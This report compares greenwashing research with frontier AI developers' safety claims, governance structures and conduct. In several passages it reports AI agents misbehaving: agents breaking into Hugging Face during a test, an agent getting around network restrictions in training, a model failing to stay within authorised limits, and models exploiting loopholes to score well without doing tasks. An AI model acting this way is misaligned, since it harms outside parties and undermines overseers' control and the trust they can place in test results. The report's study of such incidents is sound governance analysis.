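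*Sustainability performance and corporate greenwashing* (Eckberg, 2025) found a similar result with a very different measure. It analysed accusations against companies in the STOXX Europe 600 from 2011 to 2023, which four researchers had graded by severity. Company characteristics, together with year, industry and country, explained 15 percent of the variation in severity, or 20 percent from 2017 onwards. Larger companies and those with more cash faced more accusations or more serious ones. Profitability, debt, analyst coverage and concentrated ownership made no clear difference. The finding on cash is evidence against the theory that companies greenwash because they are short of money.

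### Forecasting accusations

A regression can fit past data well and still forecast badly, because it also fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. To check for this, researchers fit the model to part of the data and test its forecasts on the rest. They also need to compare its accuracy with that of a simple forecast, because if 11 percent of companies face an accusation of greenwashing, someone who predicts that no company will is right 89 percent of the time.

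Eckberg trained nine types of model on data from 2012 to 2022 to forecast which of 386 European companies would face an accusation in 2023. Forty-three of the companies faced one. The models used companies' size, finances, ownership concentration, ESG scores, and past incidents and accusations, but no information about directors or chief executives. The simple alternative was to assume that each company would repeat its 2022 record.

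A model gives each company a probability of greenwashing, and the user decides how high it must be to flag the company. Eckberg set this threshold according to how much worse it is to miss a greenwasher than to flag an innocent company. The table gives the results as numbers of companies. For each threshold, it shows the type of model that had performed best on the earlier data, either a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences.

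| Forecast for 2023 | Accused companies flagged (of 43) | Other companies flagged (of 343) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat the 2022 record | 24 | 19 |
| Random forest, both errors equally bad | 18 | 11 |
| Neural network, a miss 9 times as bad | 30 | 37 |
| Neural network, a miss 99 times as bad | 43 | 184 |
| Flag everybody | 43 | 343 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, the random forest makes 36 errors, only slightly fewer than the 38 from repeating the 2022 record. When a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the neural network does somewhat better than repeating the record. Its 13 misses and 37 false alarms give a weighted total of 13 × 9 + 37 = 154, compared with 190 for repeating the record. A random forest would have done better still in 2023, with 33 companies caught and 36 false alarms, but there was no reason in the earlier data to choose it.

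When a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the neural network catches every accused company, but it flags 227 of the 386 to do so. Eckberg reports that this lowers the total weighted error by more than 82 percent compared with repeating the 2022 record. At this weighting, however, flagging every company would also do better than repeating the 2022 record. Compared with flagging every company, the neural network lowers the weighted error by 46 percent, because it correctly clears 159 companies.

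Eckberg's method of filling gaps in the data may make some of these forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a company faced accusations over the same matter in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2022, he counted it as a greenwasher in 2022 too. The 2022 record, which is used to predict 2023, then contains information from 2023. This probably helps the simple alternative most, since the models reportedly did only slightly worse without the previous year's accusations.

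The models also needed each company's figures for the previous year, so Eckberg tested them on later years of an established group of large companies. The results do not show how well the models would work for a new company or one in an unfamiliar industry. They are also about accusations of greenwashing, which depend on publicity as well as conduct.

*Machine learning detection of manipulative environmental disclosures in corporate reports* reports better accuracy for listed Chinese companies, using financial figures, the tone of company reports and data on public interest from the search engine Baidu. Given one company that manipulated its disclosures and one that did not, its random forest would rank the manipulator as riskier 94 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of manipulators and the share of other companies it classified correctly, was 86 percent,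 compared with 50 percent for flagging every company or none.

However, this model uses the wording of the reports as well as the companies' characteristics, so its accuracy does not show how much the characteristics contribute. It is also easier to beat chance than to beat a prediction based on the company's record from the year before. *An optimized machine learning framework for predicting and interpreting corporate ESG greenwashing* (Zeng, Wang and Zeng) has the same problem. It compares its model with other tuned versions of the same algorithm, which can show which version is best but not whether any of them is better than a simple rule.

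### Whether the characteristics cause greenwashing

Even with an accurate forecast, a regulator would not know what to change. The company's ESG disclosure score had the strongest influence on the forecasts of Eckberg's neural network, but making companies disclose less would not make them more honest.

Companies choose their own directors and chief executives, and they often change several characteristics at once. A company that wants money from pension funds may appoint outside directors, list its shares abroad and link its executives' pay to emissions, all within two years. If its greenwashing score then falls, a regression provides little basis for attributing the fall to any one change. In Yu and colleagues' data, companies with more independent directors tended to come from richer countries (the correlation with national income was 0.44).

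Changes in the law can help separate these influences, but most studies that use them do not measure greenwashing. The studies of quotas for women directors, double voting rights in France and American state laws measured other outcomes, such as environmental performance. The studies of Chinese credit policies are the main exception, but their estimates are often doubtful or contradictory.

The effect of a chief executive's personality is even harder to isolate, because no law determines which companies have narcissistic chief executives. The nearest equivalent may be a chief executive's sudden death, which ends her tenure for reasons unrelated to the company's claims, although the board still chooses her successor.

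### Choosing among many possible tests

Researchers can choose from dozens of greenwashing scores and many sets of controls, and their choice can reverse a result. In one of Yu and colleagues' regressions, which includes only company characteristics, larger companies have slightly lower greenwashing scores (significant at the 10 percent level). In another, which adds country factors and foreign listings and measures profitability over five years, larger companies have slightly higher scores (significant at the 5 percent level). Yu and colleagues published both regressions, but a paper with only one could have reported either that size reduces greenwashing or that it increases it.

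Running many tests creates a risk of selective reporting, in which researchers publish only the significant results. Even if a characteristic has no real effect, ten independent tests have a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5 percent level. Tests on the same companies overlap, so the chance is lower in practice, but still well above 5 percent. Journals also tend to prefer clear results, so weak evidence can look stronger than it is even if every researcher is honest.

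Researchers could reduce this risk by announcing their score and controls before they see the results. They could also publish the estimate for every reasonable combination of the two, as Monalisa and colleagues did on a small scale with their four versions of the score.

### Which companies the evidence covers

The 111 studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed come from a narrow range of places.

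| Companies studied | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 52 |
| American | 20 |
| From one other country | 9 |
| From many countries (between 12 and 58) | 30 |

Almost half of the studies concern China, where the state has unusually strong influence over companies, lenders and the press. The true share may be higher, because the review excluded studies that were not in English. The 52 Chinese studies also provide weaker evidence than 52 independent studies would, because many of them analyse the same listed companies in overlapping years. A flaw in the shared data could therefore produce the same misleading result in many studies.

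Only nine of the 111 studies measured actual incidents of greenwashing, so a finding could appear in dozens of studies without anyone having checked it against companies shown to have misled the public.

### What pooled estimates show

Meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analyses on Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)* (Velte, 2021) reviews 54 meta-analyses. Recent meta-analyses on executives, by Wang, Devine and colleagues (2024) and by Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026), pool results on CSR and irresponsible conduct, so they do not provide an average effect on greenwashing.

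An older analysis, *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (Hussain, 2023), comes closer to measuring greenwashing because it distinguishes CSR disclosure from CSR performance. It combined 89 studies and found that most features of board governance were strongly associated with disclosure, but only a few with performance. Board size and having a CSR committee predicted both most closely.

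This pattern can make well-governed companies look more like greenwashers on gap scores. If a feature of good governance goes with disclosure 0.20 standard deviations higher and performance 0.05 higher, for example, the gap between them is 0.15 wider. A wider gap agrees with Ghitti and colleagues' result for independent directors and conflicts with Yu and colleagues'. But the extra disclosure could be honest, in which case the wider gap would not be greenwashing.

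Pooling the greenwashing studies would not settle such conflicts unless researchers first separated the studies by measure. For ten points more board independence, Yu and colleagues estimate a change of −0.11 standard deviations, and Ghitti and colleagues estimate +0.09. The simple average of −0.01 would suggest that independent directors make no difference, when the estimates may conflict because the two scores measure different things.

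### The predictors compared

Keresztúri and colleagues call the evidence on board characteristics inconclusive, and the evidence on most other predictors is inconclusive too. In the table below, a weak design compares different companies or relies on doubtful data. A moderate design follows the same companies over time or uses a change in policy. A strong design would combine a change outside the company's control with a reliable measure of greenwashing, but no predictor has been studied this way.

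| Predictor | Direction of the link with greenwashing | Consistency | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | More accusations; unclear for other measures | High for accusations, low otherwise | Weak |
| Environmental damage | Less selective disclosure | Similar in two versions of one study | Weak |
| Analyst coverage | Narrower gap, but no clear link with accusations | Low | Weak |
| Profitability | Little or none | Fairly high | Moderate |
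| Financial constraints | Probably more | Medium; cash-rich companies face more accusations | Moderate |
| State ownership | Unclear | Low, and mostly Chinese evidence | Weak |
| Family ownership | Probably no more than at other companies | Low | Weak |
| Institutional ownership | Less | Few direct tests | Weak |
| Foreign listing | Less | Two different measures agree | Weak |
| Founder control and dual-class shares | Unknown; CSR performance is often lower | Few direct tests | Weak |
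| Independent directors | Unclear | Low; major studies conflict | Moderate |
| Co-opted directors | More | One main study | Weak |
| Sustainability committee | Slightly less, if anything | Few direct tests | Weak |
| Women directors | Unclear; environmental performance is often higher | Low | Weak for greenwashing, moderate for performance |
| Chief executive's narcissism | No clear link | Few direct tests | Weak |
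| Chief executive's overconfidence | Possibly more | Low; two studies conflict | Weak |
| ESG-linked pay | Probably less | One large study | Weak |
| Chief executive's tenure and career horizon | Unknown | Hardly any direct tests | Weak |

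## How AI developers' safety claims can be compared with their conduct

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their safety claims may be cosmetic, meaning that they improve a developer's image without a matching change in its conduct. To test whether independent directors or founder control predict cosmetic claims, researchers first need to measure what each developer promises and what it does.

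### What developers publish

Developers make most of their formal safety claims in safety frameworks, system cards and voluntary commitments. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test its models for, such as skill at cyberattacks, and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A system card describes one model's capabilities, limitations and test results. Voluntary commitments are promises to governments, with no penalty for breaking them.

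In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to adopt safety frameworks and to halt models that pose extreme risks, and others had joined them by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought regulation would have to back them up.

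On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models, create a team to oversee the monitoring, let outsiders assess it and send the results to a board committee. These promises go little further than existing ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much developers publish. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators are new and some others are stricter, so the fall exaggerates any loss of openness.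 Some developers did become less open. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

The developers appear to disclose selectively. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had added, and three published evidence of how well these worked.

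Like Bloomberg's disclosure score, the index gives as much credit for disclosing bad news as for disclosing good news. A speech about keeping humanity safe adds little or nothing to a developer's score, so the index misses many of the claims most likely to be cosmetic.

### Checks on whether developers keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80) and Google (77), and Apple scored lowest, at 13. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

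These scores partly reflect what companies say rather than what they do, because they are based only on what the companies had published. A company could score zero for protecting its model weights well without disclosing it, or get the point by publishing a convincing but false description. Some points were also easy to earn. Every company got one for having a forum for sharing information, because all 16 had joined a government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

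Trackers of the Seoul promises have mostly checked whether a company published a suitable framework. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 companies, one of them a draft. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, people paid almost no attention to that question.

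The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the developers in six areas. They used 37 indicators and chose their own weights within each area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

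Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No developer got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but two years later the institute was still urging it to publish a full safety framework.

This index also relies partly on what companies say. Two of its six areas, worth a third of the overall score, rate safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves, so it assumed that their official reports were true. The index's indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A developer could reasonably decline both and still keep all its promises.

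Researchers can use independent tests of models instead of relying on company reports. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 such tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. A developer's rank therefore depends on the test and on which of its models the researcher picks. Good test results also don't prove that a developer kept its other promises, such as those about outside testing.

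### A trial gap score

Eight developers appear in both the transparency index and the safety index, so a gap score like Yu and colleagues' can be calculated for them, using the transparency index to measure disclosure and the safety index to measure performance. The gaps in the table are this report's own calculations, not published results. The last column repeats the calculation using only the safety index's grade for current harms. That grade covers safety tests, incidents and military use, so it depends less on what a developer publishes.

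| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 | Safety index, 2026 | Gap | Gap using current harms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | 0.11 | −0.87 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | −0.65 | −0.34 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | −0.75 | −0.30 |

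Comparing transparency scores with safety grades gives misleading results for DeepSeek and xAI. It makes DeepSeek look like the worst greenwasher, but DeepSeek earned most of its transparency points by publishing its model's weights and technical details. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so it has made few formal safety claims to exaggerate. xAI looks like the most modest developer only because it discloses even less than its poor safety grade would predict.

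The gaps are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Wan and colleagues sent every company a draft of its scores, and the companies' replies raised the eight transparency scores by an average of 9.7 points. These scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so replying could change a developer's gap by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is more than the gap for seven of the eight developers.

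The two indices also share some inputs. Both give credit for publishing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), for having a whistleblower policy and for rewarding outsiders who find faults. A developer that publishes its system prompt therefore raises both scores, and the effects partly cancel out in the gap between them. Using the current harms grade alone removes most of this overlap. Alibaba's gap then moves from slightly positive to the most negative, and Meta's grows from 0.06 to 0.58.

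The two indexes also cover different dates. The transparency index rates each developer's best model as of May 2025, while the evidence for the safety index runs to June 2026. A developer that changed its practices in between would appear to have a gap between its words and its conduct even if the two matched throughout.

The results are stranger when the White House study is used to measure conduct. Of the six companies in both that study and the transparency index, IBM is the most open, yet it has by far the largest gap, at 3.6. This is partly because it scored zero for protecting model weights, although it releases its main model's weights to the public.

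Even a perfect measure of the gap between claims and conduct would be of little use for finding predictors with so few companies. Among eight developers, a characteristic would need a correlation with the gap of about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The strongest predictor in Yu and colleagues' data, the share of independent directors, had a correlation of only −0.38.

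### Withdrawn pledges, pauses and delays

Dated events can show what a developer does when a promise becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

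The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse this change. Its experts saw it as part of a wider retreat, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. But if Anthropic would never have paused alone, its new policy describes its intentions more accurately than the old one, so a gap score might improve after the change. The stronger criticism is that a company can benefit from the reputation a pledge brings and then withdraw the pledge before having to keep it, which gives outsiders reason to discount its next one.

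When a developer gives up revenue to uphold a safety claim, that is evidence that the claim is not purely cosmetic. Anthropic gave up a contract with the US Defense Department rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. However, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model in connection with a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Limits on military use are worth less if the developer can't tell whether the customer respects them.

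OpenAI also delayed its own work after safety incidents. In July 2026 its agents (models that act on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another agent got around network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

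Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a further delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A company that cared only about appearances could have released the model and kept the results private.

These acts are weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety first in general. It paused only after serious incidents, when it also faced lawsuits and regulators. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites, so publicity may have contributed. The shelving may also have set OpenAI back less than it first seemed, since Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of the year.

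How long a developer takes to report an incident is also informative, but only if researchers know when the developer learned of it. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Counting from the end of the attack would suggest that OpenAI concealed its role for a week, but by its own account it did not know its role until 20 July. Outsiders have to rely on the company for that date. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will give outside evaluators "employee-like access", as the Center for AI Safety notes. These evaluators could check when staff first learned of an incident and whether training really stopped during a pause.

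## What the findings would predict about frontier AI developers

There are too few AI developers, and the scores for their conduct are too crude, to test which characteristics are associated with cosmetic safety claims. The greenwashing research can still supply predictions to test later. Five leading developers differ widely in who owns them and who chooses their directors.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Shares |
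|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the rest | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints every director | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, where Google's two founders together hold most of the votes | Alphabet is listed |
| Meta | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes | Listed |
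| xAI | Part of SpaceX, where power is concentrated with Elon Musk | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

### Size and publicity

The most consistent finding about greenwashing is that large companies face more accusations of it. All five developers should therefore face more accusations of making cosmetic safety claims than a smaller developer such as Mistral, even if they behave no worse. The evidence is good enough to support this prediction, but it covers accusations rather than conduct, and it cannot be used to rank the five because all of them are famous.

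Analyst coverage gives a weaker prediction. Analysts at Morningstar and Melius Research had already estimated the value of Anthropic's shares when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Kathan and colleagues found narrower gaps between claims and conduct at European companies covered by more analysts, so Anthropic's gap might narrow now that it is listed. But Eckberg found no clear link between coverage and accusations. Analysts also have little reason to check a safety test unless failing it would cost the company money.

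### The need for outside money

Most studies of financial constraints find that firms short of money greenwash more. On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI should make more cosmetic claims than Google DeepMind and Meta, which can fund much of their AI work from advertising profits. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed. OpenAI is reportedly seeking investment at a $1.25 trillion valuation and may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

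Anthropic's accounts show how large the need can be. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, almost twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion, and arranged to sell another $26 billion to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But it has committed to spending about $895 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Even after these sales, it must find roughly $660 billion more, almost ten years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

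A company that has just completed the largest share offering on record is not financially constrained in the usual sense, though it could become constrained if investors lost interest in AI. The size–age index would be misleading here. Anthropic would score about −3.16, which makes it look more constrained than the earlier example of a $2 billion company listed 30 years ago (−4.32).

The theory also assumes that investors reward a safe image, which may not be true for AI. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share prospectus, that the company played down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors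 to prefer a more ordinary company. A safe image may matter more to employees, customers and regulators than to investors. If so, a shortage of money would affect safety claims less than it affects green ones.

The evidence is therefore too weak to rank the developers by their need for money. In the trial scores calculated earlier, Google and Meta had larger gaps than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which does not fit the prediction, but those scores are unreliable. Profitability supports no prediction. For example, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, but the greenwashing studies give no reason to expect that this would make its claims less honest.

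Planned share sales create a separate incentive, because a person who is about to sell gains from a misleading claim if nobody exposes it before the sale. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders and the largest holders up to a year. It took much longer than a year to expose Volkswagen. Hardly any studies have tested whether short horizons lead to greenwashing, so this concern is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

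### Pay linked to safety

The one large study of ESG-linked pay and greenwashing found that companies with such pay overstated their records less. By analogy, a developer that paid its executives for measured safety results should overstate its safety record less. A single study of other industries is weak evidence for this prediction.

In 2024, after state-backed hackers had broken into its systems, Microsoft announced that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. If that part makes up 30 percent of the bonus, and the bonus 20 percent of total pay, security would determine 2 percent of an executive's pay, the same share as emissions in the earlier example. The directors judge the executive's performance, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether she had earned the money. Security is still easier to judge than AI safety, because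 a break-in is a definite event, while many of the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have never happened.

Safety bonuses would also mean little to a founder. Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A 0.001% change in the share price would change each founder's wealth by as much as a $200,000 safety bonus. The research on pay is therefore more relevant to hired executives, such as those who run Alphabet, than to founders.

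### Who appoints the directors

The major studies of independent directors conflict, so the number of them on a developer's board can't be used to predict greenwashing. Hasan and colleagues found more greenwashing at companies with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office. But Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX have each had the same chief executive since their founding, so every outside director they have had counts as co-opted. For these companies, a researcher has to find out who chooses the directors and who can overrule them.

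*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the two most unusual cases, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both raise money from profit-seeking investors and let what Fried and Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for the company's mission.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint all of OpenAI's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Fried argues that these directors are no more constrained than their predecessors, and Gioino reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, selected them. If so, the research on co-option would predict more cosmetic claims at OpenAI. But that research is mainly one study, and none of the companies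 in it had a foundation above its board.

OpenAI's history also shows that directors can be unable to use a power they have. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). No greenwashing study measures whether employees can defeat a board by threatening to resign.

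OpenAI's need for money could further weaken its foundation. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety. The change would, if anything, count in OpenAI's favour on a gap score, since the company now claims less.

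Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. This arrangement applies the reasoning of agency theory to the public instead of to shareholders.

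The trust's majority depends partly on the board's nominating committee. The trust elects three directors without restriction, but the fourth needs the consent of that committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-assisted summary of press reports. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

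A vacancy can also end the trust's majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026. By early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A database that recorded only the trust's right to four seats would not have shown this.

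Commentators disagree about whether others should be able to overrule the trust. Before the share offering, a large enough majority of investors could dissolve it. Fried approved of this because it would stop the trustees from going too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post, objects to the same arrangement because trustees who fear dismissal may never do anything that shareholders dislike. The trust agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, which would give part of that power to the executives the trust is supposed to check.

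The trust could still make cosmetic claims less likely. Its trustees elect their own successors, so the chief executive does not formally choose them as he might choose directors. They cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can elect directors who would. The greenwashing samples include no comparable body, so the direction of this prediction rests on theory alone.

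### Safety committees

The few direct tests suggest that sustainability committees reduce greenwashing slightly, if at all. Having a safety committee is therefore only weak evidence that an AI developer will make fewer cosmetic claims. A better prediction would need to consider the committee's expertise, access to information and authority.

The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee appears to have the authority to veto decisions that concern safety. But because the foundation and the company share nearly all their directors, the committee's members may have to veto plans that they or their colleagues have already discussed as directors of the company. OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model of 2026 would be good evidence that the committee is effective if it ordered them over the managers' objections, but outsiders can learn nothing about the committee from them if the managers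 made those decisions alone.

The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, which gives them some independence from the founders. Narasimhan knows how a business tests dangerous products before selling them, but that may not be enough for him to tell whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test. The committee would therefore need its own technical advisers and direct access to the test results.

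The trustees' expertise is also an issue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Su and Sauerwald's study, the outside directors who limited exaggeration had expertise in social responsibility and owned shares. Anthropic's trustees deliberately have no financial stake, so that finding only partly supports the trust's design.

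### Founders' votes

In theory, founder control could increase or reduce greenwashing, and there is almost no direct evidence on which it does. The research therefore doesn't predict whether Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX or Anthropic will make more cosmetic claims than a company with ordinary shares.

The findings predict that shareholders will be unable to force a company to act on safety concerns if its founders oppose it. For years, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times. Proposals for an outside audit of AI safety would also fail at Meta or Alphabet if the founders voted against them.

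Anthropic's founders have control that is harder to lose. They jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new shares cannot dilute this voting power. The special share disappears only after their jointly owned company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

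Anthropic's founders together own about 10 percent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent. With ordinary ten-vote shares, a 2 percent stake would carry only 16.9 percent of the votes, but the founders would still have a majority of the votes.

The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth reduces both what they would personally gain from a misleading safety claim and what they would personally lose. If a claim were expected to earn Anthropic $10 billion, the founders' share would be $1 billion before their donations and $200 million after. If it were expected to cost Anthropic $10 billion, their loss would shrink by the same amount. But they may care just as much about the money that would have gone to charity, in which case the pledge changes little.

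Ownership by pension funds and asset managers predicts less greenwashing, but the few direct tests have weak designs. It is also doubtful that these investors would have this effect at Anthropic, because public shareholders can never outvote the founders. They can still sell their shares, question managers or sue, though index funds cannot easily sell. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track that index would then have to buy its shares regardless of its safety record.

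Some of the outsiders best able to judge Anthropic's claims are investors in the company. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Google also develops competing models, which would normally give it good reason to expose a false safety claim by Anthropic, but doing so would lower the value of its own investment.

### The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

Both measures increase scrutiny of developers. Several greenwashing studies link scrutiny to more honest disclosure, especially among heavy polluters, but most compare different companies and cannot rule out other causes.

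The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Its outside assessments can deter exaggerated safety claims only by making public exposure more likely. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $2 billion to a developer, exposure would cost it $10 billion, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent. The expected cost is $1 billion, so exaggerating pays. If the auditor published the findings and this raised the chance to 30 percent, the expected cost would be $3 billion and exaggerating would no longer pay. But if only the board committee receives the findings, the chance may stay close to 10 percent.

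A voluntary government programme let some American electric utilities report reductions while their emissions rose, and the accord could have the same weakness if developers choose which systems the auditor sees. The accord's board committee adds least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety committees.

Illinois's audit law is binding, so developers cannot ignore it when an audit is inconvenient. The closest parallel is Marquis and Qian's finding that Chinese companies were more likely to back their reports with action where the government was more likely to monitor them. This suggests developers would make fewer cosmetic claims under the Illinois law than under the accord. The evidence comes from one country with a very different government, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

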